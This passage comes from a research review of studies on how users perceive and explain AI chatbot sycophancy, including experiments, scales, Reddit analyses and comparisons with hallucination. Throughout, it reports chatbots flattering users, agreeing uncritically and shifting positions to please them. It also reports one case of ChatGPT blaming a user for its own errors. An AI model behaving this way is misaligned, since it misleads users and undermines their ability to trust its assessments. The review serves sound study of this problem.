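Adapting to the user made the chatbot seem less authentic when it paid compliments and more authentic when it didn't. Across both tones, adaptation made no significant difference, so an experiment that didn't separate them would have missed both effects.

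The pattern is interesting but not strong. The effect of adaptation depended on compliments to a statistically significant degree (p = 0.033), but this interaction accounted for only about 2% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Sun and Wang describe the gap between 3.55 and 4.03 as significant, but each average has a standard error of about 0.2, which implies that neither that gap nor the one between 4.09 and 3.71 would pass the usual test for significance on its own. Even the lowest average was only slightly below the scale's midpoint of 4, so the typical participant was unsure about the chatbot's sincerity, not convinced that it was faking.

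Sun and Wang draw on persuasion knowledge to explain this. Users may take a single friendly signal at face value, but may look for a motive when the chatbot both compliments them and changes its position. Participants' written comments support this explanation. Of the roughly 56 people whose chatbot did both, 26 were sceptical, describing the chatbot as overly agreeable and possibly disingenuous or manipulative. One compared it to a human "yes man" and wrote that "you tend not to take them seriously".

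Ten participants complained about the quality of the arguments from overly agreeable chatbots. One wrote that the chatbot agreed with everything but "didn't really add much information". Complaints about insincerity were more common, and this comparison is the most direct evidence in these studies of what people doubt. Sun and Wang caution that they chose the comments to illustrate themes, not to establish differences between the groups. Participants who complained about the arguments also didn't necessarily doubt the chatbot's ability, since a chatbot may leave out a counterargument because it has none or because it is trying to please.

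People whose chatbot changed its position in a neutral tone sometimes took its agreement as a compliment to their reasoning. One doubted that it agreed because of its programming and wrote, "I think I was making good points". In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that people can often recognise excessive flattery but that changes of position in a neutral tone are much harder to detect.

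Another explanation is that some users noticed the change and approved of it. One participant thought it "totally fine for an AI to adjust" if the user had credible and valid arguments. This would be a good principle if the chatbot had adjusted because of the arguments, but its instructions were to side with the participant whatever they said. The participant could not have known this without seeing how the chatbot treated somebody with the opposite opinion.

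#### From authenticity to trust

Sun and Wang also measured cognitive and affective trust. The cognitive trust scale used word pairs such as "unreliable/reliable" and "inexpert/expert", so it is close to performance trust. Affective trust concerned care and emotional attachment, for example whether the chatbot would respond caringly if the user shared a concern. It overlaps with the benevolence part of moral trust but leaves out honesty.

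They then estimated how much adaptation affected trust through authenticity. This indirect effect was lower when the chatbot paid compliments than when it did not, by 0.16 for cognitive trust and 0.14 for affective trust. Participants who found the chatbot less authentic therefore tended to think it less expert and reliable as well as less caring.

This does not show that doubts about sincerity caused the doubts about expertise. Participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so both ratings may again reflect a single overall impression. That would also explain why the two effects were so similar in size.

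Other parts of the analysis point towards greater trust. Compliments made participants feel more strongly that they were dealing with a social being (4.10 against 3.56 on a 7-point scale), and this feeling was associated with more trust of both kinds. Adaptation made participants less irritated and less inclined to resist what the chatbot wrote, which was associated with more cognitive trust. Sun and Wang conclude that compliments and adaptation together reduced trust, but they base this on the path through authenticity and do not report average trust in each of the four groups. Increases in trust through the other paths may have offset the reduction.

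It is also uncertain how obvious the flattery was. Participants rated the complimentary chatbots at 4.97 for qualities such as warmth, politeness and praise, and the neutral ones at 4.81. The gap was larger in a preliminary test, at 5.22 against 4.52. The ratings may have been close because a polite chatbot can score well on several of these qualities without giving compliments. The neutral chatbots were also more formal, so participants may have reacted partly to informality.

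### Eager to please

A questionnaire that separates agreement from the apparent desire to please gives a clearer picture of what people dislike. The 877 readers who helped Rehani and colleagues develop their Social Sycophancy Scale came in three samples of nearly 300 each. The first sample rated 30 statements about the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers used the second sample to reduce the list to eight statements and the third to check that the result held up. The eight statements fall into three groups, or facets:

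- Uncritical agreement means that the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, did not disagree and did not question the user's assumptions.
- Obsequiousness means that it flattered excessively, appeared eager to please and put a priority on getting into the user's good graces.
- Excitement means that it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage with the user.

Participants in the second and third samples also rated how far they could trust the chatbot, how good its information was, and whether they could count on it to get a job done. The table shows the correlation of each facet with these ratings, with the second sample's figure first. Correlations range from −1 (one rating falls in exact proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (both rise in exact proportion).

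| Facet | Trust | Quality of information | Gets the job done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 | 0.05, 0.03 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 | −0.19, −0.32 |
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.29 |

People who thought the chatbot was trying to ingratiate itself trusted it less, while enthusiasm went with more trust. Agreement on its own made almost no difference. These effects largely cancelled out in the total sycophancy score, which had a correlation with trust of only −0.08 in one sample and −0.11 in the other. A survey that asked only how sycophantic a chatbot was would therefore miss most of what affects people's trust.

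The near-zero figure for agreement partly reflects its overlap with obsequiousness. People who thought the chatbot agreed uncritically tended to find it obsequious too, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.49 between the two facets. Among people who found it equally obsequious, the published correlations imply that greater agreement went with slightly more trust, at about 0.2 in each sample. Rehani and colleagues do not report this calculation, but it fits Sun and Wang's finding that a chatbot can seem more authentic when it adapts to users, as long as it does not flatter them.

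Obsequiousness lowered trust and ratings of information by about the same amount. This doesn't show that people who suspect a motive also doubt the chatbot's ability, because they were rating the information it gave, which may be poor even if the chatbot could have done better. A financial adviser who praises every investment gives clients little useful information, however much the adviser knows about finance. The rating for getting the job done has the same problem, since it takes both ability and a willingness to use it. The trust rating doesn't distinguish competence from honesty either, because its statements, such as "I can trust B", could refer to both.

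These correlations also don't show the direction of influence. A reader may have trusted the chatbot less because it seemed eager to please, or may have disliked its answers and then looked for a bad motive. The relationships are modest, with perceived obsequiousness accounting for about 7% of the variation in trust in one sample and 12% in the other.

A chatbot can seem eager to please without seeming selfish. Rehani and colleagues suggest that people may suspect a human sycophant of self-interest, such as wanting a promotion, but not a chatbot. Their questionnaire cannot settle this, because its statements describe how the chatbot behaved towards the user, not what it or its maker stood to gain. The responses do show that a loss of trust can accompany the impression that a chatbot is trying to please the user, even when nobody has mentioned a company or a profit.

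### From support to excess

Some validation is welcome, particularly from someone listening to a problem. To find out where it becomes excessive, Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote replies to descriptions of conflicts, with help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at five levels:

- A critical reply questions or corrects the user's view.
- A neutral reply neither supports nor opposes it.
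- An affirmative reply offers polite, limited support.
- A sycophantic reply praises the user and takes their side.
- A hyper-sycophantic reply endorses everything the user thinks and glorifies it.

Three specialists in human–computer interaction checked that the levels were distinguishable. The researchers then sent out one questionnaire about personal conflicts (501 valid responses) and another about conflicts at work (502). Some conflicts were about a task or decision, and others were about a strained relationship. After each reply, participants rated its sycophancy, the AI's competence and warmth, and their trust in the AI on scales from 1 to 7.

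The sycophancy ratings came from six statements that Yu and Rau call the Perceived AI Sycophancy Scale. Some suggest a motive, such as "This AI assistant seemed to be siding with me just to please me." Others are about the reply itself, such as whether it "over-validated my perspective". Each participant tended to rate all six similarly, and a single underlying factor explained 72% of the variation.

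Rehani and colleagues' participants distinguished agreement from eagerness to please, while Yu and Rau's apparently did not. This is probably because of the replies they read. Yu and Rau increased agreement and praise together from one level to the next, so participants rarely saw strong agreement without flattery. A high score on their scale shows that a reply seemed excessive, but not whether the participant objected to the agreement, the praise or the motive.

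Perceived sycophancy increased across the five levels, with an especially large jump between affirmative and sycophantic replies. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell when the replies became sycophantic or hyper-sycophantic. People apparently valued some support but lost confidence in the AI when it took their side too eagerly.

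How much flattery people accepted depended on the context. Trust and perceived competence fell most clearly in conflicts at work and over tasks, and less in some personal conflicts about relationships. Perceived warmth also peaked with affirmative replies in most cases, but in personal conflicts about relationships it rose again with hyper-sycophantic ones. People may want an ally when they are upset about a friend, but they probably need an assessment when deciding how to handle a project at work.

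In Yu and Rau's questionnaire, heavy flattery lowered perceived competence, but its effect on perceived sincerity is harder to judge. Their trust scale combines honesty and trustworthiness with reliability, so a lower score could mean that people thought the AI dishonest, unreliable or both. The warmth scale groups "sincere" with "warm" and "friendly", so higher ratings for friendliness could offset lower ratings for sincerity. The competence scale may also partly reflect perceived honesty, because it includes "credible" alongside "competent" and "knowledgeable", and people who think an AI is knowledgeable but dishonest would not find it credible.

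The researchers attribute the fall in trust and competence ratings to an impression that the AI was biased, too eager to please and less objective. This explanation, which concerns the AI's values, is plausible, but participants did not explain their ratings. They may also have thought the AI was a poor judge of quarrels because it glorified one side after hearing only that side. That would be a doubt about its competence, and it would produce the same fall in the ratings.

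The damage to trust was also small relative to how clearly people recognised the flattery, and the effect on perceived competence was similarly small. Yu and Rau's F statistic, which compares the differences between levels of sycophancy with the variation among ratings within each level, was 749 for perceived sycophancy, 61 for trust and 52 for competence.

### Why flattery raised trust in other experiments

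These results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose participants rated a sycophantic model higher on both performance trust and moral trust. Part of the explanation is that Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Sun and Wang compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that gave both sides. Yu and Rau's five levels show how the same people could produce both kinds of result. If trust rises from criticism to moderate support and falls from there to flattery, the effect of sycophancy depends on which two levels an experiment compares.

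In Naveed and Fain's conversations about policy, the strongly sycophantic version scored 0.81 points higher for respect than the accuracy-first one on a 5-point scale, but it had no detectable advantage over the unmodified model. A researcher who tested only the two extremes would conclude that users like strong sycophancy, when they may only have disliked the accuracy-first version.

The studies also differ in whether people read about a conflict or discussed their own. Rehani and colleagues' participants judged praise meant for somebody else, like the observers Rogers and colleagues describe. Yu and Rau asked people to judge replies to conflicts the researchers supplied, so the approval probably meant less to them than it would in a real quarrel. People in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations were told they had behaved well in a conflict that mattered to them, so they had more reason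 to welcome the approval and less attention to spare for the adviser's motives.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Sun and Wang's participants received the compliments themselves and many were still suspicious. Sycophancy also raised trust in the two experiments in which Cheng and colleagues had people imagine themselves in somebody else's dispute. Personal involvement may matter more than who receives the praise, since few people care as much about self-driving cars as about a quarrel with a friend. Rehani and colleagues call for research comparing recipients with observers. The obvious experiment would have both groups rate the same conversations, which none of these studies did.

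The strength of the flattery also matters. The best evidence for this comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then received no AI advice, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

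The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, even though they were the ones it agreed with. There was weaker evidence that they were also less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask whether the chatbot seemed insincere, so the lower ratings show that users thought worse of the advice but not why.

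The experiment also tested whether agreeable advice makes people's choices diverge. Among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the ordinary chatbot made more similar choices than those who received no AI advice. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect. The researchers suggest that users expect a chatbot to be somewhat agreeable and discount its agreement accordingly, but do not discount it enough when the chatbot is more agreeable than they are used to. If so, users can discount a chatbot's praise without distrusting the chatbot, because they never took the praise literally.

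Commercial chatbots are seldom as sycophantic as the versions that put people off. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average, while their more sycophantic version was far more sycophantic than existing products. Yu and Rau found something similar when they collected replies from ten current models to 20 real conflicts and had AI models score them on the six statements. Most averages were low to moderate, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8, averaged above 4.3 out of 7. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. If so, most users will seldom see flattery blatant enough to make them question the chatbot's sincerity or ability.

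## How do users explain sycophancy, and whom do they blame?

Experiments can show when people doubt a flattering chatbot, but participants rarely get to say why they think it flatters. On Reddit, people discuss this without a researcher asking. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from r/ChatGPT, a forum with 11.2 million members and no connection to OpenAI. The posts and comments date from July to December 2025 and come from 54,014 users. The researchers read those about sycophancy and grouped them by theme, including how users detected it, felt about it and explained it. They paraphrased every comment they reproduced to protect users' identities. A conference version, *LLM Sycophancy*, followed in May 2026.

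### How users catch sycophancy

The easiest sign of sycophancy to spot is stock praise, such as calling a question fantastic before answering it. Some users also distrusted offers of further help at the end of replies, which they saw as people-pleasing meant to keep them talking.

Other users relied on what they already knew. One, who was using ChatGPT to plan a startup, deliberately suggested weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported all of them. This is a better test than counting compliments because the user knew the ideas were bad. But it doesn't show whether the failure is one of competence or values, since a model that cannot judge business ideas and a model that learned to please users would both approve.

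Some users gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had offered praise. This suggests that chatbots don't have to flatter, which makes it easier to suspect that OpenAI chose to make ChatGPT do so, though the rival may simply be more capable. Others compared versions of ChatGPT. One remembered the April 2025 release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable, but OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering update to GPT-4o that April.

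Users also looked for inconsistency by asking the same question in different ways and checking whether the answer followed the wording. This is their most informative test when done carefully, because ignorance alone would not make a model's errors track the user's opinion, but it is easy to do carelessly. One user had caught ChatGPT contradicting itself about medicine, cars and current events, and concluded that it was designed to agree rather than to be accurate. Chatbots can also vary their answers by chance, so a contradiction points to sycophancy only if the answer moved towards what the user seemed to want.

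### Training, society, business or the user

The users who explained sycophancy offered four main theories, only one of which clearly treats it as a failure of values. According to Noshin and colleagues, many users believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep people engaged, attract subscribers and avoid liability. One user compared this to social networks, whose designers keep people using the product even when it harms them. In this view, ChatGPT works as designed and OpenAI's goals are at fault.

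One believer in this theory cited a copy of GPT-4o's system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. This one included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and preferences and keep the conversation natural. If the copy is genuine, OpenAI did choose part of the model's manner. But matching someone's tone is different from agreeing with their claims, and the prompt gives no evidence of a commercial motive. Preference training can also produce sycophancy without any such instruction.

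A second group of users blamed preference training, much as researchers do. They saw sycophancy as a side effect of human raters preferring agreement, not a design choice, so it lacks the motive people usually object to in a flatterer. Like the technical explanation, this theory doesn't fit well as a failure of either the model's competence or its values. It may fit best as a failure of the company's competence, in which OpenAI tried to build a helpful assistant but failed to control what its training rewarded. Someone who believes this can still blame OpenAI for carelessness, though not for manipulation.

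Other users traced sycophancy to the human writing that models learn from. One argued that people value agreeableness more than correct information, and that ChatGPT would change if society did. This theory attributes sycophancy to society's values, which leaves the user nobody in particular to blame. It cannot be the whole explanation, because developers have considerable control over how sycophantic their models are. Users reported that sycophancy varied between versions of ChatGPT, and Meta greatly reduced it in Llama without replacing the underlying network.

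Finally, some people held users responsible. One described the chatbot as a mirror that reinforces whatever tone and opinions it receives, and argued that contradictory input turns it into a yes-man. This blames the user but also implies a failure of competence, because the commenter thought the chatbot offered validation without understanding. Another thought that users shape ChatGPT collectively, and joked that other people got annoying replies because the commenter liked affirmation. This is partly true, because a developer can use ratings from the public in preference training. However, individual users have little influence over that process, and the developer decides how to use the ratings.

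None of the four theories attributes sycophancy simply to a lack of competence, with ChatGPT praising a bad plan because it cannot tell that the plan is bad. That idea appears elsewhere in the discussions. One user wrote that language models reproduce patterns instead of reasoning from evidence. Another complained that ChatGPT could not tell whether somebody who claimed to be from Mars was playing a game or had lost touch with reality. A lack of ability may explain why a chatbot makes mistakes, but not why the mistakes so often favour the user. This may be why people who tried to explain the pattern turned to training or motives instead.

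A user can also blame more than one party at once. One was sure a project would succeed because ChatGPT had praised it. After learning from others that the people-pleasing was intentional, this user lost all motivation and gave up the project. The user accepted that somebody had designed the flattery, but also felt foolish for trusting it. The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment who blamed their own prompts had not identified any fault in the chatbot, but this user had identified one and still took part of the blame.

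### How common is each explanation?

Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.46% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy, while 9.96% expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour. About 1.29% described a loss of trust. Only 0.05% named reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main cause, which would be about 72 posts and comments if the percentage refers to the whole collection. The researchers write only that "many" users held the business theory and "some" held users themselves responsible, so their data cannot show which explanation was most popular, even on this forum.

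The percentages come from counting words, which introduces several errors. The researchers searched for relevant discussions using 73 keywords taken from academic papers. The list included "letter", "press", "somewhat" and "conversation", which occur in many posts unrelated to flattery. It omitted "yes man" and "people-pleasing", although both appear in the reworded comments. The researchers acknowledge that their list may miss the informal terms people use on Reddit.

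They measured positive and negative feelings with the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a dictionary that labels words by the emotions they usually convey. Counting these words doesn't show what the emotion is about. For example, a complaint that ChatGPT calls every question "beautiful" and "perfect" contains two positive words. The near tie between positive and negative feelings is therefore weak evidence that the forum was evenly divided. At least four-fifths of the discussion also fell into neither group.

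Another problem with the figure for preference training is that it counts people who mentioned the theory, not people who believed it. Most forum comments don't explain anything, and someone who writes that ChatGPT "learned to suck up to people" may have much the same theory in mind without knowing its technical name.

Even a perfect count of the forum's comments would not show how common each view is among the public. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, while many participants in experiments did not. The researchers point out that Reddit's users are also younger, more Western and more familiar with technology than the general population. Frequent posters would be counted several times, and people in a discussion pick up explanations from one another. The comments are good evidence that some users hold these theories and of their reasoning, but estimating how common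 the theories are would require surveying a representative sample.

### Users who value the validation

Some users did not think anything had gone wrong. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often wanted ChatGPT to affirm them. A commenter who claimed to work in mental health argued that GPT-4o's replies did more than pay compliments, because they acknowledged the courage it takes to ask for help. Another cited the psychologist Carl Rogers, who believed that therapists should offer clients "unconditional positive regard". In another discussion, a user worried about someone going through a divorce who felt helped by ChatGPT, although it only flattered and never challenged her. A second user replied that this might be exactly what she needed.

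The appeal to Rogers is a better defence of warmth than of agreement. A therapist can accept a client as a person without endorsing everything the client believes, and a chatbot could be just as kind while questioning the user's account of events. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), another analysis of the same Reddit material, describes a case where this difference mattered. A user asked for advice about a conflict with a colleague, and ChatGPT said that the user's feelings were justified and that raising the issue had been brave. The user later realised that they had imagined the conflict by reading too much into the colleague's behaviour, and that following the advice would have caused a real one.

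People can also hold both views at once. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) asked LGBTQ+ people about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. One participant called chatbots "pandering" and another said they tended to be a "yes man", but both also described them as an affirming outlet for their frustrations. A transgender participant said that affirming resources could be hard to find and that even some people in the LGBTQ community were transphobic. For someone in that position, a chatbot that is certain to be supportive has an advantage over people who may not be.

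Many of these users would probably agree that the chatbot is trying to please them, or that its maker wants it to, but they don't regard this as a failure. To see flattery as a failure of values, a user must both see an aim behind it and think that aim is bad.

### The machine or its maker

In the business theory, the motive belongs to the company, but people also talk as if the chatbot itself had motives. In the comments that Noshin and Sultana collected, one user called ChatGPT manipulative, and another warned that it invites people to believe it has feelings for them. Some users thought it was blaming them for its own mistakes. One complained that ChatGPT would tell users they had misunderstood when they challenged a confident falsehood. Another argued with it over repeated errors and received links to a mental health crisis line. ChatGPT admitted the mistake only after the user got Gemini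 to confirm it.

It is hard to know how literally to take such language. People say a car refuses to start without believing it has decided anything, and "manipulative" may be a similar shorthand. Ratings are ambiguous in the same way. Rehani and colleagues asked readers of chatbot conversations to rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. Agreement that the chatbot "appeared eager to please" averaged 3.2, compared with about 2.7 for showing excessive flattery. Some readers were therefore willing to describe a chatbot in terms of what it seemed to want, but the statement was about how the chatbot appeared, so people who think software cannot be eager could still agree with it.

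### Outrage at algorithms and at companies

Research on discrimination gives better evidence on whether people attribute bad motives to machines. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies about biased hiring, inspired by a recruitment algorithm that Amazon developed and then abandoned. In most of them, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its screening process gave them low ratings. Some read that a human recruiter had done the screening, and others that an algorithm had.

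In the main test, with 770 participants, people rated the algorithm's prejudice at 59 out of 100 and the recruiter's at 75 for the same discrimination. Outrage was also lower for the algorithm, at 61 against 73, and the difference in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for this gap. The algorithm's prejudice rating was still above the midpoint, so participants did attribute some motive to it.

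The algorithm also protected the company on some of the researchers' questions, but not on others. The table shows average ratings of the company from three of the studies, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Judgment of the company | Algorithm screened | Person screened |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage before learning of the discrimination | 24 | 11 |
| Outrage after learning of it | 65 | 60 |
| Blame, anger and wish to punish | 54 | 60 |
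| Liability for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 |

People disliked hiring by algorithm from the start. Their outrage then rose less than it did for the company with a human recruiter but ended no lower, and the gap between 65 and 60 was not statistically significant. A different group that compared the two companies side by side judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly. The largest difference was in legal liability, but that question was about intentional discrimination, so people who saw less prejudice in the algorithm would also find less liability. Using an algorithm seems to protect a company mainly from being accused of intending harm.

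The reputation of an algorithm's makers also affected these judgments. In a study of 783 people, some participants learned that the algorithm came from a firm known for treating women badly, and others that it came from a firm known for treating them well. Outrage averaged 5.83 on a 7-point scale for the first firm's algorithm and 4.96 for the second's. It averaged 5.85 for a human recruiter, so the algorithm no longer drew noticeably less outrage than a person when its maker had a bad reputation. Bigman and colleagues note that participants' dislike of the sexist firm may have influenced their other answers. If the result carries over to chatbots, a compliment would seem more calculating to a user who already believes that the developer puts engagement first.

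A sample of 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies were less outraged by algorithmic discrimination than by human discrimination, and the gap was wider among those who thought they knew more about AI. The r/ChatGPT users who blamed preference training fit this pattern, since they knew something about how models work and saw sycophancy as an accident. But the user who cited GPT-4o's system prompt also had some technical knowledge and used it to argue that the flattery was deliberate.

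Biased hiring harms an identifiable group, while a person who is flattered often enjoys it. People may also find it easier to see why a company would want a flattering chatbot than a sexist hiring algorithm, since flattery could bring in paying customers. Weaker outrage at algorithms is therefore some reason to expect users to excuse the chatbot, but much less reason to expect them to excuse its developer.

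### Intelligence, human-likeness and goodwill

People may more readily attribute motives, both good and bad, to a chatbot that seems human. In another study, Bigman and colleagues described the hiring algorithm to some participants as a calculating tool and to others as something like a person with its own tastes. The human-like description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60, but outrage stayed at 52. The researchers suggest that people saw a worse motive in the human-like algorithm but were also more inclined to trust and forgive it.

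Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, give a clue to what this extra goodwill consists of. They showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant summarised the post, and for about half the participants it also listed topics and checked facts. Participants then rated how intelligent and how human-like the assistant seemed, and how much they trusted its ability, integrity and benevolence.

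The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The other columns show how strongly each kind of trust was associated with perceived intelligence and human-likeness when the researchers analyzed both perceptions together. A value of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation higher on that perception tended to be half a standard deviation higher on trust.

| Kind of trust | Average | Link with perceived intelligence | Link with human-likeness |
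|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Integrity | 4.81 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Benevolence | 4.14 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

People who saw the assistant as more human-like were more likely to think it had their interests in mind, but no more likely to think it was honest or capable. A sycophantic chatbot with a friendly, human manner might therefore seem caring even to people who doubt its honesty. People who saw the assistant as more intelligent were more likely to trust its intentions, honesty and ability, so a user who decides that a chatbot has poor judgment may also trust its intentions less. Participants were much more confident in the assistant's ability than in its benevolence, which they rated close to the neutral midpoint of 4 on average.

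This study did not test sycophancy, since the assistant displayed fixed text and could not agree with anyone. Few participants found it human-like. Mao and colleagues also measured all these impressions in one questionnaire, so participants who generally liked the assistant could have rated it higher on both human-likeness and benevolence.

### Asking users directly

We found no survey or interview study from 2025 or 2026 that directly asks users why chatbots flatter people, or whether the flattery is a failure of competence or of values, though an opinion poll may have asked something similar. The closest large study is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for which a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. One question was whether AI could develop in ways that went against their values. Claude then sorted the users' worries into categories,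 and one interview could fall into several.

Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, while 10.8% raised sycophancy. These categories describe what AI does, not why it does it, so the percentages don't show how many people worried about competence and how many about values. Anthropic defined sycophancy as a concern that AI is too permissive or agreeable and encourages delusions instead of pushing back. One American said that Claude had reinforced an inaccurate view of problems in their family and "should have been more critical of me". This person faulted Claude but did not say whether it had failed to recognise that the view was inaccurate or had recognised it and avoided saying so.

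Other surveys provide only background. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. In an Anthropic survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This distrust may make many people ready to believe that a chatbot flatters them for commercial reasons, though a person can distrust a company's decisions without thinking that it designed its chatbot to flatter.

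Experiments on sycophancy also tend to measure users' impressions of the AI rather than how users explain its sycophancy. For example, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured moral trust, performance trust, objectivity, responsiveness and the quality of the replies.

Bigman and colleagues used a method that could fill this gap. In a follow-up to their first study, 216 people wrote down why they thought the discrimination had happened, and two coders judged whether each person blamed data or prejudice. Researchers could collect and code explanations of a flattering chatbot reply in the same way, then ask participants whether the chatbot could have given an honest reply and who, if anyone, wanted it to flatter.

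## Do people judge invented facts differently from flattery?

Researchers have asked users why chatbots invent facts, but have rarely asked why chatbots flatter. Users mostly answer that the chatbot lacked information, could not check its answer or misread the question, which are all failures of competence. Few suggest that anybody wanted the answer to be false. No study here asked the same people both questions, so any contrast with flattery comes from comparing different groups.

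### How students explain hallucination

The most detailed answers come from computer engineering students at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi. In autumn 2025, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year students to describe hallucinations they had seen, how they identified them, and why they thought language models hallucinate. The students answered in their own words, and 52 of them answered the last question. One researcher labelled each passage by its content and the other checked the labels, agreeing with 93% of those about causes. They then grouped the causes into five themes:

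- Text generation was the most common. Students wrote that models predict likely words, always produce some answer, or cannot verify what they write.
- Training data came up in twenty comments, half of them about gaps in the data and the rest about errors or bias.
- General statements about AI included the view that models "cant think" or do not understand their own words.
- Misconceptions included the ideas that the model looks answers up in a database and that hallucination is a bug in the code.
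- Prompting covered requests that were unclear, incomplete or unfamiliar, and conversations that went on too long.

Models can get well-documented facts wrong because they generate text instead of retrieving it, as Shoufan and Esmaeil point out. A complete database would therefore not end hallucination, as students assumed if they thought the model invents something only when its search finds nothing. The bug theory is also too hopeful, since it implies that a programmer could find and correct the faulty line. Blaming the prompt is partly right, because a vague request leaves the model to fill in what the user meant, but a clear request does not guarantee a true answer.

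Nearly all these explanations, right or wrong, concern what the system can do or how somebody used it. A missing record, a faulty line of code or a bad prompt can produce a false answer without anyone having a motive. On Reddit, by contrast, one of the main folk theories of flattery was that OpenAI had designed it to keep people engaged.

Part of this difference may come from who answered and what the researchers asked. Engineering students learn to explain machines by their mechanisms, and they could have looked the answer up; one mentioned doing "some research". The question also contained the word "hallucinate", which suggests a malfunction, much as "sycophant" suggests a motive.

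The database theory is also popular outside engineering courses. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, discusses a poll in which 44% of regular AI users thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, while only 27% chose the correct description. People who believe the database theory will probably see an invented fact as a failed search. Another 21% thought AI follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. On either of these views, a person must have written the falsehood, which makes it easier to suspect carelessness or deceit.

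### "I take it as incompetence"

*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), a study of ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States, gives stronger evidence because its wording invited people to accuse the chatbot. Zhan, Xu and colleagues recruited 220 people who said they had received "deceptive" responses from ChatGPT, and interviewed twelve of them in early 2024. Nine of the twelve stressed that ChatGPT has no consciousness and does not deceive on purpose. One said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence."

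Most interviewees still held people responsible. Eight named the developers, who they thought should have built a system that checks its data and chooses its sources well. Five named the company that runs ChatGPT, some of them because it makes money from the product. Only one held ChatGPT solely responsible, because it was the only party they had dealt with. In the survey, 50% of the 220 respondents held the designers responsible, 21% ChatGPT itself and 10% users. People could give any of these answers without believing that the company wanted ChatGPT to give false information, just as a car maker is responsible for faulty brakes even though it wanted them to work.

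The survey figures also cover much more than invented facts. Among respondents, 54% had received oversimplified answers and 47% outdated ones, but only 16% had encountered fabricated stories. A user who blames the designers for outdated information might judge an invented court case differently.

### Answering for the sake of answering

Some users do explain hallucination by referring to an aim. Three of the people Zhan and colleagues interviewed thought ChatGPT tries to produce replies that sound coherent, whether or not they are accurate. Several of the engineering students had a similar idea, and one believed it answers "just for the sake of giving me an answer".

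Philosophers call this "soft bullshit." The Decoder's *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's spreading soft bullshit* explains that people produce it when they do not care whether their words are true but are not trying to mislead anyone about their intentions. It is neither an honest mistake nor a lie. On the definitions used so far, it is closer to a failure of values than of competence, because the system is pursuing the wrong goal. The failure is mild, though, because the system is not trying to harm or please anyone.

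This theory could also explain flattery, since a system that aims for satisfying answers would produce both confident inventions and unearned praise. The students did not always separate the two problems. When asked for examples of hallucination, one student described a model that adopted the student's own wrong solution because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong". Another counted agreeing with everything as a sign of hallucination.

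The first of these students explained the error by a motive, while most of the others wrote about data and prediction. This is only one comment, but the student, like the Reddit users who suspected a motive, was explaining an error that favoured the user.

### What people mean by "it lied"

Users sometimes say that a chatbot lied to them, which sounds like a clear accusation of bad values. Viebahn writes in *What does it take to tell a lie?* that philosophers widely accept that lying requires asserting something one does not believe, but disagree about whether it also requires an intention to deceive. Taken literally, "it lied" implies at least that the chatbot did not believe what it said.

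People are willing to say that a machine lied. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave 333 Americans a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office but does not want to be disturbed, so he tells the guest that she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot. In half of the stories the manager was in her office, and in the other half she had gone out without Ken knowing, so his statement happened to be true.

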